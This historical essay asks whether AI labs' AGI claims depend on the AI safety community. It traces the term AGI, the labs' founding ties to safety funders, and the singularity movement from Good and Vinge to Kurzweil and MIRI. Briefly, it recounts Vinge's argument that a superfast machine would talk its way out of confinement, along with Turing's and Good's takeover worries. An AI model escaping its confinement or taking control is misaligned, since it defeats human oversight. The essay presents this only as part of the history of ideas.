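# Are the AI labs' claims about AGI independent of the AI safety community?

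## What would it mean for AGI claims to be independent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do all the cognitive tasks that people can, though definitions vary widely. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) lists uses of the term ranging from a nearly omniscient computer acting on its own, through software that could replace most office workers, to chatbots that usually don't make things up. Google DeepMind, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) have done the most to bring the idea to the public. The labs' AGI narrative is their leaders' public claim, made to investors and governments, that AGI is achievable, near and of decisive importance.

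Like the labs, people in the AI safety community tend to think that AGI is possible and may come soon. The community is a loose network of researchers, writers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. It includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, and much of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Unlike the labs, most people in the community want AI development to go more slowly or under much tighter control.

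Critics accuse AI safety advocates of helping to bring about the thing they fear. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) described people who warn of human extinction as some of the AI industry's biggest champions. Landau-Taylor, writing as an opponent, goes further and argues that the warnings inspired the labs in the first place. A common reply is that the companies would talk up AGI anyway, so a few more voices make little difference. This reply holds only if the labs' message doesn't depend on the advocates.

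### The counterfactual argument

The underlying worry is older than the current labs. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it an attention hazard, a risk that arises from merely drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even when these are already "known". He reasoned that someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of options to search, and anyone who points to the most potent ones does part of the searching for them. For instance, if a country's public debate dwells on defence against viral attack, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon. Bostrom added that just showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it.

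AGI roughly fits this pattern. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that AGI could be immensely powerful and could also escape its builders' control. The power is easier to grasp, so the minister may remember only that part and fund a national programme to build AGI before a rival does. Bostrom limited his paper to true information, and whether AGI is near is disputed (Landau-Taylor thinks that nobody has a good argument for any date). But believing that AGI is near is enough to start a race, so for AGI the term needs a slightly wider sense: the risk that drawing attention to a powerful technology makes others race to build it, whether or not the forecasts turn out right.

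The counterfactual argument accepts this risk and tries to show that safety advocates add little to it. It compares what happens when they speak with what would have happened if they had kept quiet:

1. Publicity about AGI can start or speed up a race, because it persuades states and investors that AGI is worth racing for.
2. The leading labs publicise AGI to the same audiences, and would do so whether or not safety advocates spoke.
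3. Publicity does little extra harm when the audience would hear the same message anyway.
4. So safety advocates who publicise AGI do little extra harm.

Premise 2 is that lab leaders talk to investors and governments about AGI and would do so without the advocates. The first part is hard to deny, but the second is questionable. If advocates convinced the labs' founders to believe in AGI, then without the advocates the labs might never have spread this message, or might have done so years later.

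The case for a connection rests on how three labs were founded. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 and took early money from Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to the same circle. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, months after Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues, citing safety as a reason, and founded Anthropic in 2021 with money from wealthy backers of effective altruism.

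The three labs' origins are linked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in remarks reported by Windows Central that Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they feared Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator, and that some of its people later left to form Anthropic. If he is right, any influence that advocates had on DeepMind passed partly to OpenAI and Anthropic, so finding that influence at all three labs would be weaker evidence than it seems.

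This history weakens the counterfactual argument most as a claim about the past. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leading figures in 2013, one of them then the head of MIRI, why a campaign to raise awareness of AGI would help when it might well inspire people to speed up the research. Both, he says, granted that this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it. This is one man's recollection, published in a polemic twelve years later, so it deserves some caution. But an advocate who had answered in 2013 that the labs would say it all anyway would have had a weak case, because DeepMind was then a small company and the other two labs didn't exist.

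An advocate who gives the same answer now is in a much better position, because the labs exist and have products to sell. Landau-Taylor disagrees. He expects lobbying to repeat the old mistake with a new audience. Once advocates persuade the US government that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, he thinks, it will respond as it has to other powerful technologies, by driving research for military ends. For that to follow, though, the advocates would have to tell officials something the labs wouldn't otherwise have told them, and we can't tell from the founding histories whether they would.

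Premise 3 has a weakness that would remain even if the labs were wholly independent. Bostrom thought it a mistake to assume that further discussion of a public idea can do no harm, because each new discussion makes the idea more salient. An official might also believe a worried critic more readily than a company with shares to sell. So the safety community's warnings may still have made a difference, even if officials would have heard the same claims from the labs anyway.

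### Four senses of "independent"

People who argue about whether the labs' claims are independent often mean different things by "independent". Suppose a doctor tells her patients that walking protects the knees. One of them, who owns a shoe shop, paints "Walking saves your knees" on his window and sells more shoes.

Independence in origin depends on who had the idea first. The doctor had it before the shopkeeper, so the shopkeeper's claim is not independent of the doctor's in this sense. For AGI, the labs and the advocates could both have taken the idea from someone earlier.

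Independence in content depends on whose arguments and words a claim uses. The shopkeeper repeats the doctor's reason for walking. If he had painted "Walk to work and save the bus fare" instead, the argument would have been his own, even if the doctor had got him interested in walking. Similarly, a lab could get the belief that AGI is possible from advocates, then defend it to investors with arguments about revenue that no advocate ever made.

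Causal independence concerns whether the claim would have appeared anyway. If a shoe manufacturer would have sent the shop a poster with the same slogan the next spring, then the doctor brought the sign forward by some months, which is a small but real effect. Similarly, the labs' AGI narrative is historically dependent on the AI safety community to the degree that it would not have arisen, or would have arisen later, without that community. A two-year delay would be partial dependence.

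A claim is independent at the margin if it would continue now without its source's support. Suppose the doctor retires, but the shopkeeper keeps the sign in his window because it sells shoes. His claim now has almost no marginal dependence on her, although he borrowed every word of it from her. The reverse can also happen. A shopkeeper might think of the slogan himself, but customers believe it only because the doctor keeps confirming it. When she leaves, sales fall and he removes it. For the labs, marginal dependence is the degree to which their AGI narrative would weaken if safety advocates fell silent today.

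Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the last two senses. Landau-Taylor uses evidence about how the labs began to draw a conclusion about lobbying now. Defenders of publicity point to how vocal the labs are today, and may be tempted to conclude that the earlier advocacy was harmless too. Both inferences need further argument.

The labs' and the safety community's claims about AGI may also have a common cause, a third factor that produced both. If the doctor and the shopkeeper had both taken their views from the same newspaper article about knees, she would not have caused his sign, even though they agree, they know each other and she spoke first. One candidate in the case of AGI is the singularity movement, the older futurist circle around the Extropians and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which expected superhuman AI and mostly welcomed it. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship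 With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with a profound influence on Thiel's early AI investments and with inspiring a DeepMind co-founder. She also says he at first wanted to hasten the singularity, and MIRI was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. So a founder who took up the idea of AGI in those years may have been influenced more by the older enthusiasm than by the later alarm. Research results are another candidate, because engineers and people worried about AI may separately reach the same conclusion if larger models keep doing better.

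A common cause may explain only part of the resemblance between the labs' claims and the safety community's. For example, lab founders might have got their belief that AGI is possible from futurists, but their sense that it mustn't fall into the wrong hands from safety advocates.

To judge whether the claims are causally independent, we also have to decide whom to imagine away, which is difficult. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, illustrates this with the launch of ChatGPT. The essay guesses that the team justified the launch in safety terms by reasoning that someone else would do it if they didn't, though the researcher doesn't remember the reasoning well. But it points out that the most likely "someone else" was another set of researchers nominally motivated by alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), who were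 excusing their own work in the same way.

When three people push a car that two could move, it would still move if any one of them didn't push, but not if none of them did. Similarly, "it would have happened anyway" can be true of a single advocate or lab but false of the community as a whole.

### Who belongs to the AI safety community

To imagine what the labs would claim without the AI safety community, we have to know who belongs to it, and the name helps little. Landau-Taylor recounts that the people most worried about extinction first called their field "AI safety", switched to "AI alignment" when people with smaller concerns took over the first name, and then lost the second name the same way. He calls them "AI Doomers", which he admits is rude. Defining the community by its members' main concern works better, but that definition includes some of the people who matter most to this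 question and excludes others.

Shane Legg has long said that advanced AI could be dangerous, but he has also spent his career trying to build AGI. He and Hassabis met Thiel through a summit run by Yudkowsky's institute. Musk signed the 2015 letter and gave $10 million for safety research. *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about that year's meetings, puts him among the "AI worried" with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and Hassabis and Sutskever among the "AI hopefuls". Yet Musk later founded xAI, which Salon counts among the firms racing for AGI, and Sutskever had signed the same letter as Musk. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early paper that helped move the field towards experiments, and he later led the effort to scale up the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to 10,000 graphics processors. He justified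 scaling partly by arguing that safety research needed stronger models.

Legg, Musk and Amodei all count as members of the AI safety community if stating worry about AI is enough, but if membership depends on their daily work, Legg and Musk don't count and Amodei's case is arguable.

Where we draw the boundary of the AI safety community can decide the answer before anyone has looked at the evidence. If the community includes Amodei, Anthropic's message is the community's own message and is dependent by definition. That tells us nothing about whether an essay or a lobbying campaign by somebody outside the labs had any effect. If the community includes only people who have never been involved with a lab, it shrinks to a few writers and institutes, and the people they most influenced count as evidence that the labs came to AGI independently.

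It is probably more useful to leave the labs' builders out of the safety community and treat their beliefs as the thing to explain. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the staff of MIRI are then the possible influence, and Legg, Musk and Amodei are people they may have influenced. Musk still fits badly, because he funded advocacy as well as a lab. A person's classification can also depend on the date. According to Landau-Taylor, leaders of effective altruism backed the labs' recruiting from 2015, and prominent figures began to criticise the labs in public only in 2022. The same person could therefore be an insider in 2016 and an opponent some years later without having changed his mind about AGI.

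### What evidence could settle it

Dated texts are the best evidence about origin and content. If a founder uses an argument that an advocate published years earlier, the founder probably got it from the advocate, and a shared odd phrase is stronger evidence of this than a shared argument. Texts are much weaker evidence about causation, because the founder may not have read the advocate's work, and two people can have the same idea.

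Founders' acknowledgements help show where they got the idea of AGI, though founders have reasons to slant them. Altman has described AGI as far outside the mainstream in 2014, and Fortune (2025) reports his recollection that pursuing it was "cancelable" and could ruin a career. If so, founders had few people other than AGI's advocates to pick up the idea from, which makes it more likely that those advocates influenced them. But Altman's recollection also flatters him, because it makes him one of the few people who took AGI seriously at the time.

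Court records are harder to distort. Witnesses risk a penalty for lying under oath, although they testify years after the event and usually have a side in the case. Private emails released in litigation aren't sworn, but their writers didn't know how things would turn out. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison has reproduced part of an October 2022 email from *Musk v. Altman*. In it, Altman tells OpenAI's board that he would like to release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own hardware, and to do so before the company's rival Stability or anyone else. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Altman was reasoning as a competitor, whatever OpenAI was telling the public about its mission. One email about one release can't show why the company believed in AGI, but a series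 of emails from 2015 might.

Funding records show who had contact with whom, and how early. The forum post *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists the main items its author found through "some googling": seed money for DeepMind from Tallinn and Musk, $30 million for OpenAI from Open Philanthropy (a large funder close to effective altruism), and for Anthropic $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as well as investments by Tallinn and others. The post also raises the question of what would have happened without this money, which the records can't settle because other investors might have stepped in. Nor do the payments prove that funders persuaded founders, since a founder who already believed in AGI would naturally look for donors who believed in it too.

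Firms whose founders had no ties to the AI safety community come closest to a control group. If several of them arrived at the AGI narrative on their own, then something other than the community's advocacy can produce it. But a company that began talking about AGI after ChatGPT may have copied OpenAI, in which case its claims are no more independent than OpenAI's were.

This history provides little evidence about whether the labs' claims would change if the advocates stopped talking about AGI, because the advocates have never stopped. The closest thing to a test came around 2022, when prominent advocates began to attack the labs in public. The labs kept making the same claims, so they don't seem to need the advocates' approval. But these advocates were still telling everyone that AGI was coming and would matter enormously.

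## Who coined the term AGI?

Two people coined the term "artificial general intelligence" independently. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in a 1997 paper about future wars. Around 2002, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. The labs' use of the term goes back to Legg and Goertzel, but researchers had been pursuing the goal since the 1950s.

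### Human-level AI before the name

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to hold a summer workshop on what they called "artificial intelligence". *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), a feature in MIT Technology Review, quotes their plan to make machines "form abstractions and concepts", solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Another pioneer, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do (Wikipedia, *Artificial general intelligence*). In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting human-level general intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted.

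These researchers had no separate word for general intelligence because that was what they meant by "artificial intelligence". The worry that thinking machines would take control is about as old as the goal of building them. In a 1951 radio broadcast, which Heaven also quotes, Alan Turing said that such machines would probably soon surpass us and that we should expect them to take control.

A separate name became useful once "AI" had come to mean something narrower. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013) for Yudkowsky's institute, Goertzel says he began working on general intelligence at 16 and found that it had little to do with what academic and industrial AI researchers were doing in the 1980s. He took a doctorate in mathematics instead, and privately called his own interest "real AI".

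### Gubrud's warning about war

Gubrud (1997) wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. His main subject was the assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. He argued that two rival states with assemblers couldn't keep a stable peace. If each generation of assemblers doubles the number of machines, a state that starts one generation late, which might be only fifteen minutes, has half its rival's weapons. Both sides would therefore feel pressure to start first, and perhaps to strike first.

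Gubrud introduced AGI as a second route to the same danger. He observed that people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. Machines that could replace them would remove that limit, even if nobody built an assembler. He defined AGI as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems didn't have to be conscious or work like a brain.

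So the first known user of the term was warning about a catastrophe, but Gubrud doesn't fit the AI safety community well. He wrote three years before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute, mostly feared what states would do to each other, and proposed arms control and an international security system. He knew the argument that machines would escape human control, and cited the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", but he found it even more frightening that such a technology might be divided between armed rivals. He relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec for his forecast that computers would match human brains within a few decades.

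Gubrud's paper doesn't seem to have influenced the people who spread the term. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says that someone pointed out the paper to him a few years after he had begun using the phrase. This independent second coinage suggests that the phrase was fairly obvious, and that the labs would have found another name for their goal if Legg had never thought of it.

### Legg's suggestion

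Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, a start-up also known as Intelligenesis, which tried to build a digital mind on the early internet. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, written the month the company closed, Goertzel (2001) defined "real AI" as programs with "general intelligence, self-awareness, autonomy, integrated cognition, perception and action".

In about 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since it implied that everyone else's AI was fake, so he emailed friends for ideas. Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but preferred it to the alternatives. Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI", but that made existing systems "weak AI", which seemed to insult their builders. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the view that a machine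 which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Goertzel is recalling this years later, and his dates aren't reliable (he gives 2005 for the book, which came out in 2007). But *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter written for the book, supports his account by listing the book as forthcoming under the title "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". The phrase was in use by 2002, apparently as a subtitle before it became the title.

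### What the word meant before 2010

Legg told MIT Technology Review that he hadn't thought a clear definition necessary, and that he was thinking of a field of study more than something to build. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book was more specific. According to Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, the book contrasted AGI with "narrow AI" and described it as able to solve general problems without being confined to one domain, as a human can. According to the book's preface, such a system would also be expected to have some self-understanding and control over itself, which is similar to the self-awareness and autonomy in Goertzel's 2001 definition.

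Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and in 2007 proposed their own, which does not mention humans or jobs. It defines intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At the 2010 AGI conference, Goertzel offered a formal definition of how general an intelligence is, as distinct from how strong it is. He also conceded that no real system would ever be totally general.

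Gubrud had asked whether a machine could take a person's place. By 2010, the researchers who used the term treated generality as a matter of degree, which makes it much harder to say when someone has built AGI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article, says that AGI was once a term for technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped. The meaning has slipped, but it was never fixed, and the term's origins were not purely technical, since Gubrud was warning about war and Goertzel was looking for a book title.

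People still disagree about how to define AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

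### Yudkowsky's talk in 2000

Yudkowsky had met this group before he wrote his chapter. In 2000 he gave a talk at Intelligenesis, and Legg has said his serious interest in superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) began with that talk. Legg later suggested the name AGI, and eight years after that he co-founded the first of the three labs. Somebody who blames safety advocates for the AI race could treat this history as important evidence.

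The date of the talk weakens this argument. When Legg heard it in 2000, Yudkowsky still wanted to hasten the singularity, and only later came to believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Without Yudkowsky there would have been no talk, but Legg would still have heard it if Yudkowsky had never become alarmed. The second comparison is the right one for judging whether *safety advocacy* produced the labs' claims.

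Legg also heard the talk at a company that was already trying to build a general digital mind. The talk probably gave him the idea of surpassing human intelligence, or made him take that idea seriously, more than it gave him the goal of general AI.

Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter is harder to classify, because his institute was turning its attention to the danger of AGI in these years. Most of the chapter is about how general intelligence works. He divides intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. This was a contribution to AGI research, and a reader who wanted to build AGI could have seen it as helpful.

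### The AGI conferences

Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal of promoting the idea was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's work. In 2005 he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality. Goertzel persuaded him that AGI could solve the biology of ageing. Klein had little success raising money from investors and decided that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general. So before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, people were publicising AGI to help fund research on it, not to prevent a catastrophe.

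The two men organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Admission was free, and they paid the costs themselves, with Klein paying most. The first full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008, and it became an annual event. Goertzel kept it neutral between methods and avoided basing it on the older work on human-level AI, because he thought earlier researchers had tied the goal too closely to their own approaches. Some participants did come from that tradition. Paul Rosenbloom had worked on Soar, a long-running attempt to model human thought in a single program, and Selmer Bringsjord's logic-based approach went back to McCarthy.

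Most mainstream researchers thought AGI was a disreputable subject. Legg told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that even in 2010 he and his co-founders met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, thought the idea was loony. Even the friendlier audience at the 2009 Singularity Summit had doubts. Discover reported that when the engineer Itamar Arel suggested there that AGI might be about ten years away and asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed.

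At the Bethesda workshop, Goertzel realised how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even research projects, that they kept quiet about for fear of damaging their reputations. If he is right, these researchers already had the goal without Goertzel or Yudkowsky, but needed it to become respectable. Goertzel had an interest in believing that there was a large hidden demand for his conference, and he admitted that nobody can know how the field would have developed without him. But his 2013 claim to have found an existing movement is more modest than a claim to have started one.

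### The split over risk

The early AGI researchers and Yudkowsky's institute knew each other well. Fridman (2020), in *Ben Goertzel*, introduces Goertzel as a former director of research at the institute, and he was still one of its advisers in 2013. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, begin by listing what they agree on, including that technology could prevent involuntary death and that people could improve themselves by merging with it. They also agree that humanity is on a risky course.

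They disagreed about what to do. In a 2010 blog post Goertzel had rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably wipe out humanity. Some of the institute's supporters said that everyone would die if Goertzel's company, Novamente, ever succeeded. They said the same about all AGI projects, but it put them in direct opposition to the programme he was trying to build.

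By 2013 the institute wanted to create an academic field of "Friendly AI", and Muehlhauser asked for advice from Goertzel, who had already created a field. Goertzel thought that the name wouldn't catch on and that the institute defined its problem too narrowly, as making sure that the first self-improving machines would be friendly and stay so. He preferred to talk about raising the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values as AI passes the human level, since that would include people who didn't expect one self-improving machine to decide everything. He shared some of the institute's concern, but he saw it as one topic within AGI research, while the institute thought it had to come first.

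Goertzel also asked Muehlhauser whether many researchers were secretly working on Friendly AI, or wanted to but were held back by stigma. He said AGI had had such researchers around 2003, and that a new field would be much harder to start without them. This suggests he thought interest in building AGI had developed without the institute's help.

### How far AGI stands apart from concern about risk

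The research programme is more than forty years older than organised concern about AI risk. The term "AGI" is also older if we count from Gubrud, but about two years younger than Yudkowsky's institute if we count from Legg's suggestion. Even so, Legg and Goertzel chose it to promote a book and a research goal. The people overlapped much more. Yudkowsky wrote for the book, Goertzel worked for the institute, and both belonged to a wider futurist circle. Goertzel has said that he found some of the book's contributors among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits, and among believers in the singularity. Similarities between the AGI researchers and the institute may therefore come from the futurist circle they shared.

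How the idea spread after 2010 is a separate question. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked Goertzel how AGI had gone from the fringe to the mainstream. He named the conferences, Legg's use of the term at DeepMind, and contact between AGI's early promoters and powerful people in technology. He also credited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which he thought had made Yudkowsky's ideas acceptable to readers such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk, whether or not they shared the fears. "It put the AGI thing out there," he said. In 2013 he had advised the institute to find someone to write roughly this kind of book, a popular one about the singularity that centred on safety, because it would help Friendly AI.

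## Did the singularity movement shape Silicon Valley first?

The singularity movement, to which Goertzel and Yudkowsky both belonged, formed before either man had much of an audience. A technological singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people take over invention, making progress too fast for people to follow. The movement had admirers in Silicon Valley before there was organised concern about AI risk there. It influenced both people who set out to build AGI and people who later tried to stop them, so the labs and the AI safety community share an origin. But Yudkowsky's institute also ran the movement's main conference, so it is hard to separate the movement's influence from the institute's.

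### Good and Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the idea its standard form in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument holds only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

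Good was both hopeful and worried. His paper opens by claiming that man's survival depends on building such a machine early, but he also made the benefits depend on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. He wrote this in an autobiographical note that the writer James Barrat made public in *Our Final Invention* (2013).

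Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the singularity its name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he wrote for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought human extinction was one possible result, and that there might be worse ones.

He also doubted that anyone could control such a machine. He argued that a machine thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out. Building strict rules into it would make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Governments couldn't stop the process either, because the advances are so valuable that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

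That last argument closely resembles the probable reasoning behind ChatGPT's launch, that if OpenAI didn't do it, someone else would. Vinge's version predates Yudkowsky's institute by seven years and DeepMind by seventeen, so the labs needn't have taken the idea from safety advocates. Vinge concluded that nobody can prevent the singularity, and the labs had to add the claim that they should get there first.

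### How Moravec and Kurzweil arrived at their dates

Vinge based his forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate how much hardware would be enough. He explained that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. At the rate prices were falling, he expected machines of that power to be cheap in the 2020s.

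Moravec also attributed AI's long record of disappointment to a lack of computing power. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter from his book of that year, he argued that the computers available to AI researchers had barely improved between 1960 and 1990. Hardware became cheaper, but research budgets shrank just as fast, and a typical program ran on roughly the computing power of an insect's brain. When the available power began to rise in the 1990s, programs started to read text and recognise speech. His argument is an early relative of the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models trained on more data with more computation will reach general intelligence without a fundamentally new idea.

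Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for text-recognition software and music synthesisers, turned the same kind of extrapolation into a theory of history. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He explained this by positive feedback, in which people use each generation of technology to make the next, and he argued that when a method such as shrinking transistors runs out, they find another. He opened the essay by half-jokingly promising $40 trillion to anyone who understood it, and he placed himself in a line from the mathematician John von Neumann through Good and Vinge.

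His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* contains the dates that made him famous. Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he fitted a curve to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y, then

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

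For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.5. Six times 4.5 is 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16. So $1,000 should buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second that year, the equivalent of one human brain.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from a second calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his book. He assumed that the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing and that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. One year's new computers would then perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains (ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each). Kurzweil called this the Singularity and dated it to 2045.

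His own curve reaches 10²⁶ only in 2049. It gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for 2045, which makes the new machines about 24 million times as powerful as all human brains. The difference matters little, because he had no particular reason to choose a billion. As AI Impacts points out, he expected a single year's new computers to match all human brains in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that wouldn't be disruptive enough.

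Exponential curves also make this kind of date look more reliable than it is. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil assumed, his curve delays the $1,000 brain by only eight or nine years. But hardware trends don't show when people will have the right software. Kurzweil expected to get it by reverse-engineering the brain, with good models of every region by the mid-2020s. Nobody has such models, and the recent progress in AI came from training very large networks on text and other data. So even if human-level AI arrives when he predicted, it won't be by the method he described.

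Kurzweil has kept to his predicted dates. Adam Becker's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The publisher's description of Kurzweil's latest book says that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade, with the Singularity by 2045. These predictions are very close to the labs' AGI narrative, and Kurzweil had published them by 2005, five years before DeepMind was founded.

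### From a mailing list to Google

The people who first gathered around these ideas called themselves Extropians. Their leader, the philosopher Max More, defined "extropy" in *The Extropian Principles* (1996) as a measure of such things as intelligence, energy and growth. They wanted to live forever and expand into space, and most were libertarians. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper the Observer, called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on Goertzel's website, their magazine had several thousand subscribers, and their well-known supporters included Moravec, Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine. A list of basic Extropian reading includes both Moravec's *Mind Children* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

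Their email list influenced later events more than the magazine did. Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins on it, and the two of them founded the Singularity Institute with Sabine Atkins in 2000.

Kurzweil reached far more people. *The Singularity Is Near* became a bestseller, and in 2006 he, Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. It ran until 2012, and DeepMind's founders approached Thiel at the 2010 Summit. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which taught executives about fast-moving technologies at a NASA site near Google's headquarters. Google was one of its backers, and in December 2012 it hired Kurzweil to work on language understanding.

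Larry Page, who co-founded Google, seems to have held beliefs much like the movement's. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts a party at which Page argued with Elon Musk about AI. According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Moravec had similarly presented intelligent machines as humanity's children and successors. Tegmark is on the other side of the argument, having co-founded an organisation that warns about AI, and Page has said little in public on the subject.

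It is unclear how much of this Page learned from the movement. He told an interviewer in 2000, years before the first Summit or Kurzweil's bestseller, that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google. His father was a computer scientist who had worked on AI. Page may have hired Kurzweil because he already agreed with him.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is a clearer case because he uses the movement's word. In 2017 he told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that he totally believed in the singularity and expected it within thirty years, when a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000.

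### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

In its early years, Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, shared the singularity movement's enthusiasm. MIRI says its founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When the institute obtained charitable status, Yudkowsky announced in a notice published by the Foresight Institute that his institute's long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. The topics of SL4, a mailing list he set up in 2001 and to which Shane Legg contributed, included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", according to Salon.

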